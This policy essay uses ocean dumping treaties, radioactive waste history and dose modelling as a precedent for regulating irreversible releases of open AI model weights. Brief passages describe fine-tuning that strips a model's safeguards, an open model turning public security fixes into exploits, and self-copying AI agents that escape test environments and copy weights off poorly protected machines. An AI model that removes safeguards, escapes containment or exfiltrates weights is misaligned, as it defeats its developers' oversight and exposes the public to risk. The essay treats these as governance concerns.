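# Ocean dumping law as a precedent for governing AI model releases that cannot be undone

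## What dumping law is, and why releasing model weights cannot be undone

Ocean dumping law is the set of international rules on the deliberate disposal of waste at sea. Most of it rests on two treaties. The London Convention of 1972 banned the dumping of some substances and required permits for the rest, and the London Protocol of 1996 bans all dumping except of a short list of materials. Dumping is hard to undo. A barrel on the floor of the deep Atlantic will probably stay there, and any leak may come decades after officials approved its disposal. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar decision when they consider publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Because anyone can copy published weights, no one can recall them. Whether dumping law is a useful precedent depends on how closely releasing weights resembles dumping waste.

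### From barrels off California to two treaties

People have thrown waste into the sea for centuries, mostly believing it would do no harm far enough from land. By the late 1960s, countries were dumping millions of tonnes a year (Mead, 2021, *The Ocean Is Not a Dumping Ground*), including mud dredged from ports and rivers, mining residues, industrial waste and ash from power stations. Many states also permitted the dumping of sewage sludge (IMO, *43rd Consultative Meeting of Contracting Parties to the London Convention*). After the world wars, armed forces had sunk surplus munitions, including chemical weapons.

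The dumping of radioactive waste is unusually well documented. *Sea disposal of radioactive wastes* (1994), by Sjoblom and Linsley of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), dates the first operation to 1946, about 80 km off the coast of California. Over the next 48 years, 13 countries put roughly 140 petabecquerels into the oceans (one petabecquerel is a million billion atomic decays a second). About two-thirds of that radioactivity came from six submarine reactors and part of an icebreaker's reactor, which the Soviet Union sank with damaged fuel in the Kara Sea, in the Arctic. Most of the remaining third was packaged low-level waste that eight European states, above all the United Kingdom, dropped in the Northeast Atlantic. The number of containers dumped is a poor measure of the radioactivity that went into the sea. The United States sank more than 55,000 at three Pacific sites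 before it stopped in 1970, yet Pacific dumping by all countries accounts for less than 1% of the world's total dumped radioactivity.

For decades each government decided for itself what could be dumped at sea. A United Nations conference on the law of the sea called in 1958 for every state to prevent pollution from radioactive dumping, and the IAEA published guidance in 1961, but neither step created a permit system or a ban. In June 1972, governments at the UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm considered draft articles for a dumping treaty. Less than six months later, a meeting in London adopted the Convention, which entered into force in 1975. Its preamble states that the sea has a limited capacity to absorb waste and render it harmless. In keeping with that view, the original rules prohibited the worst substances, including high-level radioactive waste, and let national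 authorities license the rest. Low-level radioactive waste could be dumped with a special permit until the parties voted to ban the practice in 1993.

The Protocol reversed the Convention's presumption. States adopted it on 7 November 1996 (CIL, *1996 Protocol to the 1972 Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution*) and meant it eventually to replace the Convention. According to IMO's *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes*, it makes precaution a general obligation, so parties must take preventive measures when harm is likely, even without conclusive proof of cause and effect. It also prohibits burning waste at sea and exporting waste for others to dump. New parties that meet certain conditions can phase in compliance over up to five years.

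The Protocol is still far from replacing the Convention. It came into force on 24 March 2006, more than nine years after its adoption, and the two treaties still run side by side. The *Report of the Forty-Sixth Consultative Meeting and the Nineteenth Meeting* of the Contracting Parties to the London Convention and London Protocol (2024) records 87 states in the Convention, 55 in the Protocol and 101 in the two combined as of the joint meeting in autumn 2024, which implies that 41 belonged to both. Croatia's accession in May 2025 raised the Protocol's number to 56. The Dutch Treaty Database's *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* lists the United States, Brazil and Argentina as having signed the Protocol in 1997 and 1998 but not ratified it. China ratified it in 2006, and Russia is not on the list.

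The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency in London, acts as secretariat for both treaties. Their parties meet together once a year, and the October 2025 session was the forty-seventh for the Convention and the twentieth for the Protocol. IMO's *Consultative Meetings of Contracting Parties* lists the usual business as the assessment of wastes, radioactive material, carbon storage and marine geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the ocean, for instance to slow climate change). Scientific groups meet separately and report to the parties. Environmental organisations and industry associations attend as observers, including Greenpeace and a forum of oil companies. National authorities, rather than an international office, issue dumping permits, and the treaties set what they may permit and on what conditions.

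Mead, drawing on IMO figures, estimates that dredged material makes up 80–90% of all the dumping they license today. This amounts to about 500 million tonnes a year in the parties' waters, and roughly a tenth of it is contaminated.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, at great expense, and they hold what the model has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers. Customers send in text and get text back, and the developer can refuse requests, close accounts, fix a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge.

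An open-weight release includes the model's weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open-source" for releases that also include the training data and code, which others need to replicate the work. Few developers release all three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. The missing data hardly matter for a rule about irreversible release, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

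Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models come with "no undo button". One reason is that every download is a perfect copy, which anyone who holds it can pass on. If the developer deletes the original from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files, the copies elsewhere still work. A licence also does little to control how people use those copies. Users in China allegedly put Meta's open-weight models to military uses that the licence expressly prohibited.

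The other fact is that anyone who holds the weights can alter or remove the model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the results of this training are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so further training, known as fine-tuning, can change them. According to Özcan and colleagues, this can be done at little cost. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose, a failure that standard tests often miss. A developer who later finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it.

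So a release is irreversible in a fairly strict sense, because the developer cannot take the weights back. This does not mean that every release is dangerous or that every harm from one is permanent. The largest models need expensive hardware to run, and an old model matters much less once better ones are freely available.

### What open release is good for, and what it risks

Many users are attracted to open models because the developer loses control of them. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model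 on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code. People who build on a downloaded model don't have to worry that a supplier will raise the price or discontinue it, and they can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings. Open models can also be cheaper. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best open model three index points behind the leading closed model, at 60% of the price.

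The size of the economic benefit is much less certain. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's output. They also cite a count by GitHub, the code-hosting platform, of nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, almost double the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They acknowledge that both figures are proxies. The first covers science in general, and the second measures activity rather than value. Still, a rule based only on the dangers of release would leave out a large benefit.

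The same features create the dangers, since a criminal can adapt an open model without permission just as a Māori broadcaster can. Özcan and colleagues worry most about models that could help a motivated person of average expertise create a pathogen or automate a cyberattack. They concede that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by mid-2025, but argue that waiting for it would be a mistake. More recent evidence on cyberattacks comes from an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. In a test by researchers, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases. Because a fix reveals where the hole was, an attacker could use this freely downloadable model, which no one can now withdraw, to exploit holes before users receive the repairs.

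### How far open models trail closed ones

The danger a release adds depends partly on how good open models are, and they are now very good. On a composite score from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's open Llama 2, from 2023, scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had an open model that scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

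Recent estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones run from about three months to most of a year. Raschka (2026) counted the days that open models took to match scores closed models had set earlier, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can finish.

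Other methods put open models further behind. Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This is plausibly because developers tune their models to the public tests, in which case the shorter estimates understate the lag. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months.

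For someone writing a rule, the disagreement is not very important, because even ten months is short compared with the nine years the London Protocol took to enter into force. The lag does give regulators some warning. The abilities of today's best closed models are a rough guide to what anyone will be able to download within the year, so regulators can study a dangerous ability while a developer can still switch it off.

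### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Dumping and open release are both deliberate, so a rule can apply before the waste is dumped or the model is released. Both also expose people who had no say in the decision to risk. Sjoblom and Linsley note that the pressure to restrict dumping came especially from smaller countries that did no dumping themselves. A country with no AI industry is in a comparable position when a company elsewhere publishes a model.

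Dumped waste and released weights are both hard to recover, but for different reasons. In Sjoblom and Linsley's totals, liquids account for less than 1% of the radioactivity dumped. Nearly all of it was in reactors, drums and other solid objects, at sites that governments have since reported. Raising a reactor from the Kara Sea would be costly and perhaps unwise, but it is a single object in one place. Nobody knows where all the copies of a popular model are, and recovering a thousand would achieve nothing if one remained. On this point, the case for caution beforehand is stronger for weights than for waste.

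The comparison is weaker on other points. Nobody wants the waste, and dumping was just a cheap alternative to disposal on land. A state that gave it up had to pay more to put the same material somewhere else, but the rest of the world lost nothing. Weights are valuable to the people who download them, and a ban on release destroys much of that value. Access through a developer's servers replaces some of it, but a farmer without an internet connection cannot use those servers.

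Dumped waste is also easier to regulate than model weights. It stays where it sinks or disperses and becomes more dilute, its radioactivity declines, and officials can measure it in tonnes or becquerels and set a limit. Released weights don't stay in one place, dilute or decay, and a limit on quantity would make no sense because one upload can supply the whole world. Any part of dumping law that relies on quantities, or on the sea's ability to absorb waste, will need a substitute before it can apply to models.

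Writers on AI governance have mostly looked for precedents outside dumping law. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Some propose controlling advanced chips in the way fissile material is controlled, and many discuss an international agency like the IAEA. Critics reply that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies do much of AI development. Hatz answers that a dissimilar precedent can still supply concepts, show what fails, or make an ambitious proposal thinkable, and that it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

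The dumping treaties have had a much smaller part, mainly as an illustration of precaution. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that states therefore have a duty to regulate AI that might threaten human survival. They cite the 1972 treaty as one of a list of treaties. Yet while nuclear arms control mostly tries to stop states from acquiring something, the dumping treaties govern whether someone who already lawfully holds material may put it where no one can get it back. A developer with a finished model is in much the same position as that holder. Releases are also public, since a release that nobody can find serves no purpose, so the objection that AI is hard to detect has less force against a rule on releases than against a rule on development.

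## Deciding which acts the rule covers

Anyone writing a rule on release first has to define the act, because the definition determines who needs permission. Article III of the London Convention, in the text reproduced by the IEA Database Project (1972), an archive of environmental treaties, defines dumping as "any deliberate disposal at sea of wastes or other matter" from a ship, aircraft, platform or other artificial structure at sea. Deliberately sinking the vessel or platform also counts. The definition doesn't mention harm, which is considered later, when an official checks the treaty's lists to see whether anyone may dump the material.

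### The elements of the definition

The word "deliberate" limits the rule to intentional acts. If a storm washes a container overboard, the owner has not dumped it, so the Convention needs no separate clause on accidents. A captain who throws cargo into the sea to save the crew does act deliberately, so both treaties make an exception. It applies only if dumping appears to be the only way to avert the danger and will very probably do less damage than the alternative. A government may also permit otherwise banned dumping in an emergency that has no other feasible solution, after consulting IMO and the countries likely to be affected. Hu (胡, 2024), in *向海洋倾倒放射性物质的国际法规制*, a Chinese legal study of radioactive dumping, points out that neither treaty limits these emergencies to events at sea, so a crisis on land might also qualify.

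Whether an act is "disposal" depends on what someone does with the material. The Convention defines "wastes or other matter" as "material and substance of any kind, form or description", so a cargo is not exempt just because somebody would pay for it.

"Sea" means all marine waters except a state's internal waters, such as harbours. Under the Protocol, each party can either apply the treaty's rules in its internal waters or use its own effective controls.

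The last element, the vessel or structure, has caused the most trouble. Both treaties define vessels and aircraft as craft of any type, but neither defines "other man-made structures at sea".

The IEA Database Project's *London Dumping Protocol* (1996) shows that the later treaty widened the definition of dumping to include storing waste in the seabed from a ship or structure at sea, and abandoning or toppling an offshore platform solely to dispose of it. The treaty also replaced disposal "at sea" with disposal "into the sea".

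### What the definition leaves out

Waste that enters the sea from a river or a pipe on land is not dumping, because it doesn't come from a ship or structure at sea. Both treaties also exclude waste from a ship's normal operations, such as oily water from the engine room. This exclusion doesn't apply to waste carried by a ship whose business is disposal, or to the residue from treating that waste on board. Otherwise, a dumping company could have claimed that all its dumping was normal operation. The treaties also don't cover waste that comes directly from extracting seabed minerals.

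Placing something in the sea "for a purpose other than the mere disposal thereof" is not dumping either, if it isn't contrary to the treaty's aims. Laying a telephone cable, for example, is not dumping. Under the Protocol, the owner may also abandon the cable on the seabed when it is no longer useful.

Unlike the other gaps, the exclusion for state vessels depends on who acts. Neither treaty applies to ships and aircraft with sovereign immunity, such as warships. Each party must make sure that its immune vessels act consistently with the treaty's purpose, but governments disagree about what this requires. According to Hu, some hold state ships to the same standard as private ones, while others think notifying the IAEA is enough. Under the Protocol, a state can declare that the rules bind its immune vessels, but only that state may then enforce them. The gap matters because the Soviet and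 Russian navies were among those that dumped radioactive material.

The drafters knew they were leaving out serious hazards. In Article XII of the Convention, the parties promised to work through other international bodies against pollution from oil, ships' operating wastes, radioactive pollutants from all sources, and chemical and biological weapons. A narrow definition is easier to defend when other rules cover what it leaves out, but here the results were mixed. A separate treaty, MARPOL, covers ships' operating wastes. For pollution from land, Article 207 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to adopt laws but sets no detailed limits. According to the London Convention and Protocol Secretariat's *Legal advice on the application of the London Protocol* (2022), no international instrument covered discharges from land pipelines, though Hu lists regional agreements for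 the Mediterranean and the Black Sea that do address radioactive waste from land.

New technology keeps producing acts that are hard to classify under the definition of dumping. In 2024 the Contracting Parties to the London Convention and London Protocol discussed rocket parts that launch companies drop into the sea. A company lets a spent stage fall on purpose, which looks like disposal, but the aim of the flight is to reach orbit. British officials were considering a licence for launches that might leave such parts in UK waters. The parties asked for more information and closer contact with the UN's space bodies.

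### Is it dumping to bury waste under the seabed?

Although the Convention banned the dumping of high-level radioactive waste, several nuclear states began in the 1970s to study whether they could bury it in the deep ocean floor. Parmentier (1999), in *Greenpeace and the Dumping of Wastes at Sea*, names eight countries that spent millions of dollars a year on the idea, including the United States, Britain, France and Japan. Parmentier campaigned against dumping for Greenpeace, but other records confirm the research. Engineers considered drilling holes, lowering containers on winches, and dropping heavy projectiles that would bury themselves in the mud. They hoped the sediment would isolate material such as plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,000 years.

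Whether this was legal depended on whether the Convention covered disposal "at sea" or only disposal "into the sea". *Sea-Bed Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* (Gündling, 1984) sets out both readings. The English text uses "at sea", which easily includes a ship that drives a canister into the seabed. The French and Spanish texts, which are equally authentic, can mean "into the sea". If "the sea" is only the water and the surface of the seabed, a canister buried deeper has not gone into it, and burial is more like disposal in a mine on land.

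Gündling rejected the narrow reading because the Convention's purpose is to protect the marine environment as a whole, its preamble refers to a UN resolution on the seabed and subsoil, and other treaties treat water, seabed and subsoil as a unit. Gündling accepted that the parties could amend the Convention to allow burial, but thought they should wait for reliable evidence that the waste would stay isolated. Gündling's reading seems better, because under the narrow one a state could have escaped the ban on dumping the most dangerous waste by burying it a few metres below the seabed.

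Legal experts met in December 1983 but did not agree on whether the Convention covered burying waste under the seabed. A British minister later told Parliament that, when the parties met in February 1984, governments generally agreed that the Convention was the right forum but not on whether it applied. The minister said they also agreed that nobody should bury waste until the method was shown to be technically feasible and environmentally acceptable (Hansard, 1985). In 1990 the parties voted that the existing moratorium on dumping low-level waste also covered its burial from the sea. Hu argues that high-level waste must then be covered too, since it is more dangerous, but notes that the resolution was not binding and that some states questioned its reasoning.

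The Protocol settled the matter for its parties by defining dumping to include storage in the seabed from ships and structures, and "sea" to include the seabed and subsoil. It exempts repositories accessible only from land. A state may therefore store waste in rock under the sea through a tunnel dug from its coast, but placing the same waste in the same rock from a ship is dumping. The United States, which took part in the research, has not ratified the Protocol, so only the Convention's older wording binds it.

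The Protocol entered into force 23 years after the first formal discussion in 1983. During that time, the agreement to hold off was probably more useful than any legal argument, because it stopped states from acting on whichever reading suited them.

### The water from Fukushima

Japan's release of treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station raised the question of the land boundary again. Since the plant's meltdowns in 2011, its operator has had to store large amounts of contaminated water. The operator removes most radioactive substances other than tritium, a form of hydrogen, and since August 2023 has released the treated water through a tunnel that runs from the shore under the seabed.

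The legal dispute began before the discharge. Greenpeace, South Korea and Japan submitted papers to the parties' 2021 meeting, where the parties asked for legal advice despite Japan's objection. The London Convention and Protocol Secretariat answered in July 2022. A tunnel or pipeline is not a vessel, aircraft or platform, so the treaties could apply only if it counts as one of the "other man-made structures at sea", a term they do not define. Guidelines from 2000 listed lighthouses, buoys and offshore transfer facilities as possible examples.

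Most of the advice favours Japan. The Protocol mentions pipelines only as objects that an owner may leave in the sea, and it exempts repositories reached from land, which suggests that a structure joined to the land isn't "at sea". The Law of the Sea Convention also lists pipelines and outfalls under pollution from land, and lawyers usually prefer a specific provision to a general one.

The opposing argument starts from the purpose of the treaties. During the seabed dispute, Spain argued that dumping should depend on where the waste ends up, however it gets there. On that view, using a tunnel would not exempt the disposal from the rule. The Secretariat's advice cites a 2014 opinion that the parties could treat outfall pipes as structures at sea, either by amendment or by resolution. At a later meeting, several delegations called this a major expansion of the treaties, while others said that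 precaution required them to act. The Secretariat left the decision to the parties and suggested that they could also write a new instrument for discharges from land.

By their autumn 2024 meeting, the Contracting Parties to the London Convention and London Protocol had not decided whether the treaties cover Japan's discharge of treated water from Fukushima, according to the meeting record. China said that the discharge violated the treaties' objective and spirit. South Korea asked for continued monitoring and full disclosure, and Russia wanted data from before and after each release. Japan maintained that the treaties do not cover discharges from land, and France agreed that these meetings were the wrong forum. Britain, the United States and several others expressed confidence in the monitoring by Japan and the IAEA, which had judged the radiological effects negligible. The parties noted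 these views but made no ruling, which favors Japan because it can continue the discharge unless they agree that the treaties apply.

Japan has the stronger case under the existing text, but the line is odd, because releasing the same water from a tanker a kilometre offshore would have counted as dumping. Hu wants the parties to amend the definition to cover radioactive discharges from land, with restrictions first and a ban later. The drawback is that a treaty about a few identifiable ships would start to govern power stations, hospitals and other ordinary activities on land.

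### Drawing the line for model weights

Both disputes came from a definition that depended on the route. An AI rule that covered only "uploading weights to a public repository" would have the same problem, because a developer could instead share the file directly between users' computers, or publish only the numerical differences between a new model and one that is already public. Spain's test of destination works better here. A workable definition of release might be any deliberate act that gives a model's weights, or enough information to reconstruct them directly, to people the developer has not identified and cannot stop from passing them on.

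| Act | Is it a release? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing full weights | Yes | The developer chooses to give up control of the copies |
| Giving weights to vetted users | No, while the group stays small and known | The developer can hold each recipient to a contract |
| Theft or leak | Not by the developer, but yes by a person who posts the file | The developer made no decision to publish |
| Publishing a training method or dataset | Usually not | Someone else must still train a model |
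| Hosting a copy | Not if the original release was lawful | The host adds little to the copies in circulation |
| Releasing a modified version | Yes, if it adds a dangerous ability or removes a safeguard | The new file creates a risk that the old one did not |

Of these categories, vetted access turns into public release most easily. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights publicly. The rule should take into account how many people receive the weights and whether they have to secure them. If anyone can get access by ticking a box, the developer has in effect published the weights.

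Theft needs a different rule because a permit requirement can't prevent a release that nobody at the company chose to make. That rule should require developers to guard the model file against theft. A thief who posts the file acts deliberately, so the ban on release would apply to them, but it is unlikely to deter someone already willing to steal a model.

The exclusion for methods and datasets is worth keeping even though it leaves a gap. Publishing research lets other people check and improve it, and nobody can turn a method into a working model without paying for the computing power. The gap widens as computing power gets cheaper. Datasets of a closed model's answers are a harder case, because others can use them to train an imitation (distillation). The dumping treaties exempt waste from a ship's normal operations, but not when the ship's business is disposal. Similarly, a company that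 answers customers' questions inevitably gives away some of what its model can do, and this shouldn't count as release. A service set up mainly so that others can reproduce the model is more like the disposal ship.

Hosting a lawful copy of a model is not a new release, but a site that knowingly keeps a stolen model online helps spread it. Regulators' powers over such sites are a matter of enforcement.

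Modified versions are the hardest to handle because people publish so many of them. If each one needed permission, the regulator would spend much of its time reviewing harmless changes of tone or language. A new version should need permission only if it adds a material risk beyond what people could already do. Even a version with no new abilities might do so, for instance if someone compresses a dangerous model so that it runs on an ordinary laptop.

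The rule should expressly cover state developers. If it copied ocean dumping law's exemption for warships, a defence ministry could publish a model that a private company could not, and the downloaded file would be just as hard to recall.

### Other AI hazards that nobody can recall

Models that design biological sequences are the easiest to classify. Researchers train them on DNA or protein data and often publish the weights so that other laboratories can use them, which is a deliberate release. Some developers leave data on viruses that infect humans out of the training set, but others can add it back through fine-tuning. Biological models can also be much smaller than a leading chatbot, so a rule that applied only above a certain size or training cost could miss them. The dumping treaties avoid this problem by covering matter of every kind and then sorting it by hazard, and an AI rule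 could do the same.

How the rule treats self-copying agents, meaning AI systems that act on a computer and could install themselves on other machines, should depend on how they get out. Launching an agent in order to spread it resembles dumping, while an agent getting out of a company's test environment against the developer's wishes resembles an accident, which calls for rules on containment and emergency response. In tests published in 2025, leading agents could do several of the steps needed to copy themselves, such as renting servers and copying weights off poorly protected machines, but struggled with others, such as identity checks. Agents have improved a great deal since.

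It also matters which weights the agent copies. An agent that copies a closed model's weights to an outside computer has leaked them. If anyone can already download the weights, the new danger comes from the running system, which may have money, passwords and access to other computers, and a rule on release would do little to reduce that danger.

AI-generated text is closest to pollution from land. Enormous numbers of people and companies put it on the web, mostly for ordinary reasons, and no single post makes much difference. Nobody can remove it all afterwards, and developers may collect it as training data for later models, whose output can become narrower or less accurate as a result. A regulator could not usefully require a permit at any point in this process. Rules at the source are more promising, such as requiring the companies that run the models to mark their output, if those who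 collect the data also filter it better. An operator who publishes millions of fake pages is more like the owner of a single large discharge pipe, and regulators can reasonably treat such operators separately.

### The objection that weights are a product

Developers of open models can object that none of this should apply to them, because they are distributing something people want. The treaties partly support this objection. They cover "wastes or other matter", so a material isn't exempt just because it has value, but the act must still be disposal. A developer who publishes weights for others to use has a purpose other than getting rid of them. On a literal reading of dumping law, the closest equivalent is placement, such as laying a cable, which doesn't count as dumping.

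Unlike waste, weights have willing users, so a regulator has less reason to be suspicious of every release, but that doesn't mean a good purpose should exempt a release from review. The treaties exempt placement only if it isn't contrary to their aims, so someone still has to assess the likely effects. Governments later found this condition too vague for ocean fertilization, where companies and scientists add nutrients to the sea for a purpose of their own, and they negotiated specific rules. With weights the same problem would come up constantly, because almost every developer can name a useful purpose, and that purpose doesn't limit what other people do with the file.

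## Assessing harm that may take decades to appear

Once a rule covers an act, someone has to estimate the harm the act will do. For dumped radioactive waste, this meant predicting what would happen to drums on the seabed over thousands of years. Scientists split the problem into steps, from the contents of a drum to the dose a person might get from eating shellfish, and the doses they calculated were very small. Governments still disagreed about whether dumping was acceptable, because the calculation couldn't determine how certain they needed to be or who should bear the risk.

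### How scientists followed the waste from drum to person

An assessment starts with what is in the waste. OSPAR's *Historic Dumping of Low-Level Radioactive Waste in the North-East Atlantic*, a fact sheet from the commission that protects those waters, reports that more than 150,000 tonnes of material containing 42.4 petabecquerels of radioactivity were dumped from 1949 to 1982. Tritium accounted for 15.6 petabecquerels, alpha emitters such as plutonium for only 0.7, and beta emitters such as caesium-137 for the rest. The mix matters at least as much as the total. Tritium loses half its radioactivity in about 12 years, while plutonium-239 takes about 24,000. Radiation protection standards treat alpha radiation as 20 times as harmful as the same absorbed dose of beta or gamma radiation.

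The next step is to estimate when the radioactivity gets out. Containers had to reach the seabed intact and hold the waste for a few years while short-lived substances decayed. After that, the steel corrodes and seawater slowly leaches radioactivity out of the concrete or bitumen inside. The planners expected this leakage and relied on the ocean to dilute it. Modellers describe the leakage with a "source term", a schedule of how much of each substance escapes each year.

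In *Une évaluation de l'impact radiologique sur les populations humaines et sur l'environnement*, Chartier and Menard (1990) of France's atomic energy commission assessed the impact of all the deep Northeast Atlantic dumping on people and the environment. They took their source term, the estimate of what leaks and how fast, from the 1985 site review by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The source term covers 30 radioactive substances and assumes that leakage began in 1949. In this estimate, tritium escapes over 199 years, plutonium-241 over 299 years and plutonium-239 over 100,000 years.

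Their computer model divides the world's oceans and the sediment beneath them into 55 boxes. Currents and turbulence move radioactivity between the boxes. Some of it sticks to particles, sinks and ends up buried. For each year, the model gives the concentration of every substance in every box.

Chartier and Menard then imagined a small group of people whose habits expose them more than almost anyone else. Each person eats 600 grams of seafood a day, including 100 grams of molluscs, and spends 2,000 hours a year on the beach. For each route of exposure, the model uses the most contaminated of the boxes that could plausibly supply it. The yearly dose from eating one substance in one kind of food is

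dose = A × F × P × D

where A is the concentration in seawater, F is how much more concentrated the substance becomes in the animal, P is the amount eaten in a year and D is the dose from swallowing one becquerel.

For americium-241 in molluscs, F is 20,000 cubic metres of water per tonne of food. A person who eats 100 grams of molluscs a day eats 0.0365 tonnes a year. If each cubic metre of seawater contained one becquerel of americium, that person would swallow 1 × 20,000 × 0.0365 = 730 becquerels a year. F is only 50 for fish, which is why molluscs matter much more than fish in the results. The person's total dose is the sum of the doses from all substances and routes.

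### The result, and when it peaks

The highest dose to any member of this imaginary group peaks at 0.36 microsieverts a year around 2150, about 200 years after dumping began. The recommended limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, roughly 2,800 times as much. The dose stays above 0.1 microsieverts a year from about 100 to 800 years after the start of dumping. Molluscs caught off northern Europe, far from the dumpsite, account for the largest share of the dose, about half for the two substances that contribute most.

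Plutonium-241 contributes the most to this peak because it decays into americium-241, which has a half-life of 432 years, and the model includes the dose from that americium in the plutonium's total. Almost none of the plutonium-241 itself would be left by 2150, since half of it decays every 14 years. So part of the hazard grows after the waste is on the seabed, and physicists can predict this growth because they know what each substance decays into and how fast.

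The collective dose, which is the sum of the doses to everyone in the world, reaches 49,000 person-sieverts over 100,000 years. Carbon-14 accounts for 55% of this and plutonium-239 for 31%. Both contribute much more to the collective dose than to the peak individual dose because they last long enough to give tiny doses to a very large number of people.

The last step is to convert dose into risk, and radiation authorities now assume a fatal cancer risk of about 5% per sievert. At that rate, the peak dose gives each person in the most exposed group roughly a 1 in 55 million chance of a fatal cancer for each year of exposure. The collective dose would correspond to about 2,500 deaths over 100,000 years. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which recommends the 5% figure, advises against using it to predict deaths from minute doses to huge populations, so the figure of 2,500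 deaths is best used to compare options.

### How far the numbers could be wrong

Chartier and Menard compared their results with those of a British model that used the same source term. Counting only realistic routes of exposure, their model gave a peak of 0.29 microsieverts, about 13 times the British model's 0.022. Both peaks came after about 200 years. Chartier and Menard attributed the difference mainly to how the models are laid out and how they treat the exchange of radioactivity between water and sediment. An American model with its own source term gave 0.8 microsieverts after only 17 years, all of it through a food chain starting near the dumpsite. Chartier and Menard say that model badly underestimates how long deep water takes to rise.

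Animals could also carry radioactivity up faster than currents do. To test this, Chartier and Menard calculated the dose to someone who ate 60 grams a day of fish or squid caught at the dumpsite, 4,000 metres down, although nobody fished below about 1,500 metres at the time. After about 40 years, the dose was 22 microsieverts a year, or 2.2% of the limit. They also modelled a food chain from worms that feed on contaminated mud, through small crustaceans and squid, to larger fish. When they raised the assumed feeding rates of the worms and crustaceans tenfold, the doses rose a hundredfold, though the worst case was still only 6 microsieverts. They called the results for these food chains very uncertain.

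The collective dose estimate depends on weaker assumptions. Chartier and Menard assumed that fish catches would stay at their 1975–81 level, and that diets would not change, for 100,000 years. They took the figure for carbon-14 from separate global models because their own model wasn't suited to it.

These disagreements did not change the conclusion for people, because every estimate was far below the limit. Wildlife was less clearly safe. Chartier and Menard estimated that molluscs at the site could receive 5.3 times the upper end of their natural radiation dose, while the British estimate was 2.3 times. Regulators had assumed that whatever protects people also protects other species, which Greenpeace and some scientists disputed. That assumption is poorly suited to a site that is far from people but full of animals. Chartier and Menard did not expect significant harm to whole populations,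 but they had no data on how several important groups of seabed animals take up radioactivity.

To improve the data behind such models, the NEA created a research programme, CRESP, in 1981. Its main aim, according to the NEA's *Co-ordinated Research and Environmental Surveillance Programme*, was to understand how radioactive substances move through the sea. *Deep-sea disposal*, by Hagen and Ruegger, describes researchers measuring currents, taking sediment cores, watching animals settle on dummy drums and inspecting real drums that research ships had recovered. According to OSPAR's summary, the final report found no evidence of environmental harm and calculated public doses at 0.002% of the recommended limit. That is 0.02 microsieverts, very close to the British estimate.

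The absence of observed harm by 1995 is good evidence about only some of the routes by which the waste could expose people. In the French model, doses from food caught at the dumpsite peak about 40 years after dumping began, so CRESP was sampling there at about the right time. Doses to people on the coast peak more than a century later. No survey in the 1990s could check those doses, so regulators had to rely on physical modelling.

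### Setting a limit by working backwards

The London Convention banned the dumping of high-level radioactive waste and left the IAEA to define it. The agency issued a provisional definition in 1974 and revised it in 1978 and again in the mid-1980s. Hagen, who worked at the IAEA, and Ruegger, of the NEA, explain that, for the last revision, experts worked backwards from the highest dose they would accept to calculate how radioactive the waste could be.

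The experts argued over whether the starting dose should be 5 millisieverts a year or 1, and chose 1. They assumed that dumping would go on for 1,000 years, not 40,000 as in the earlier calculation. Some wanted 100 to 300 years, but the models were not valid for such short periods. For each substance, the agency ran one model for water near the dumpsite and another for the rest of the ocean, and used whichever predicted the higher concentration. The calculation gave the largest amount of each substance that could safely escape each year.

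Inspectors would have struggled to check a limit on leakage at the bottom of the sea, so the experts converted it into a limit on the waste itself. They assumed that ships would dump 100 million kilograms a year in one ocean basin. If the models gave a leakage limit of 10<sup>17</sup> becquerels a year for some substance, for example, the waste could contain at most 10<sup>9</sup> becquerels of it per kilogram, averaged over 1,000 tonnes. A separate clause banned dumping used nuclear fuel and the most radioactive waste from reprocessing it, regardless of the calculated limit.

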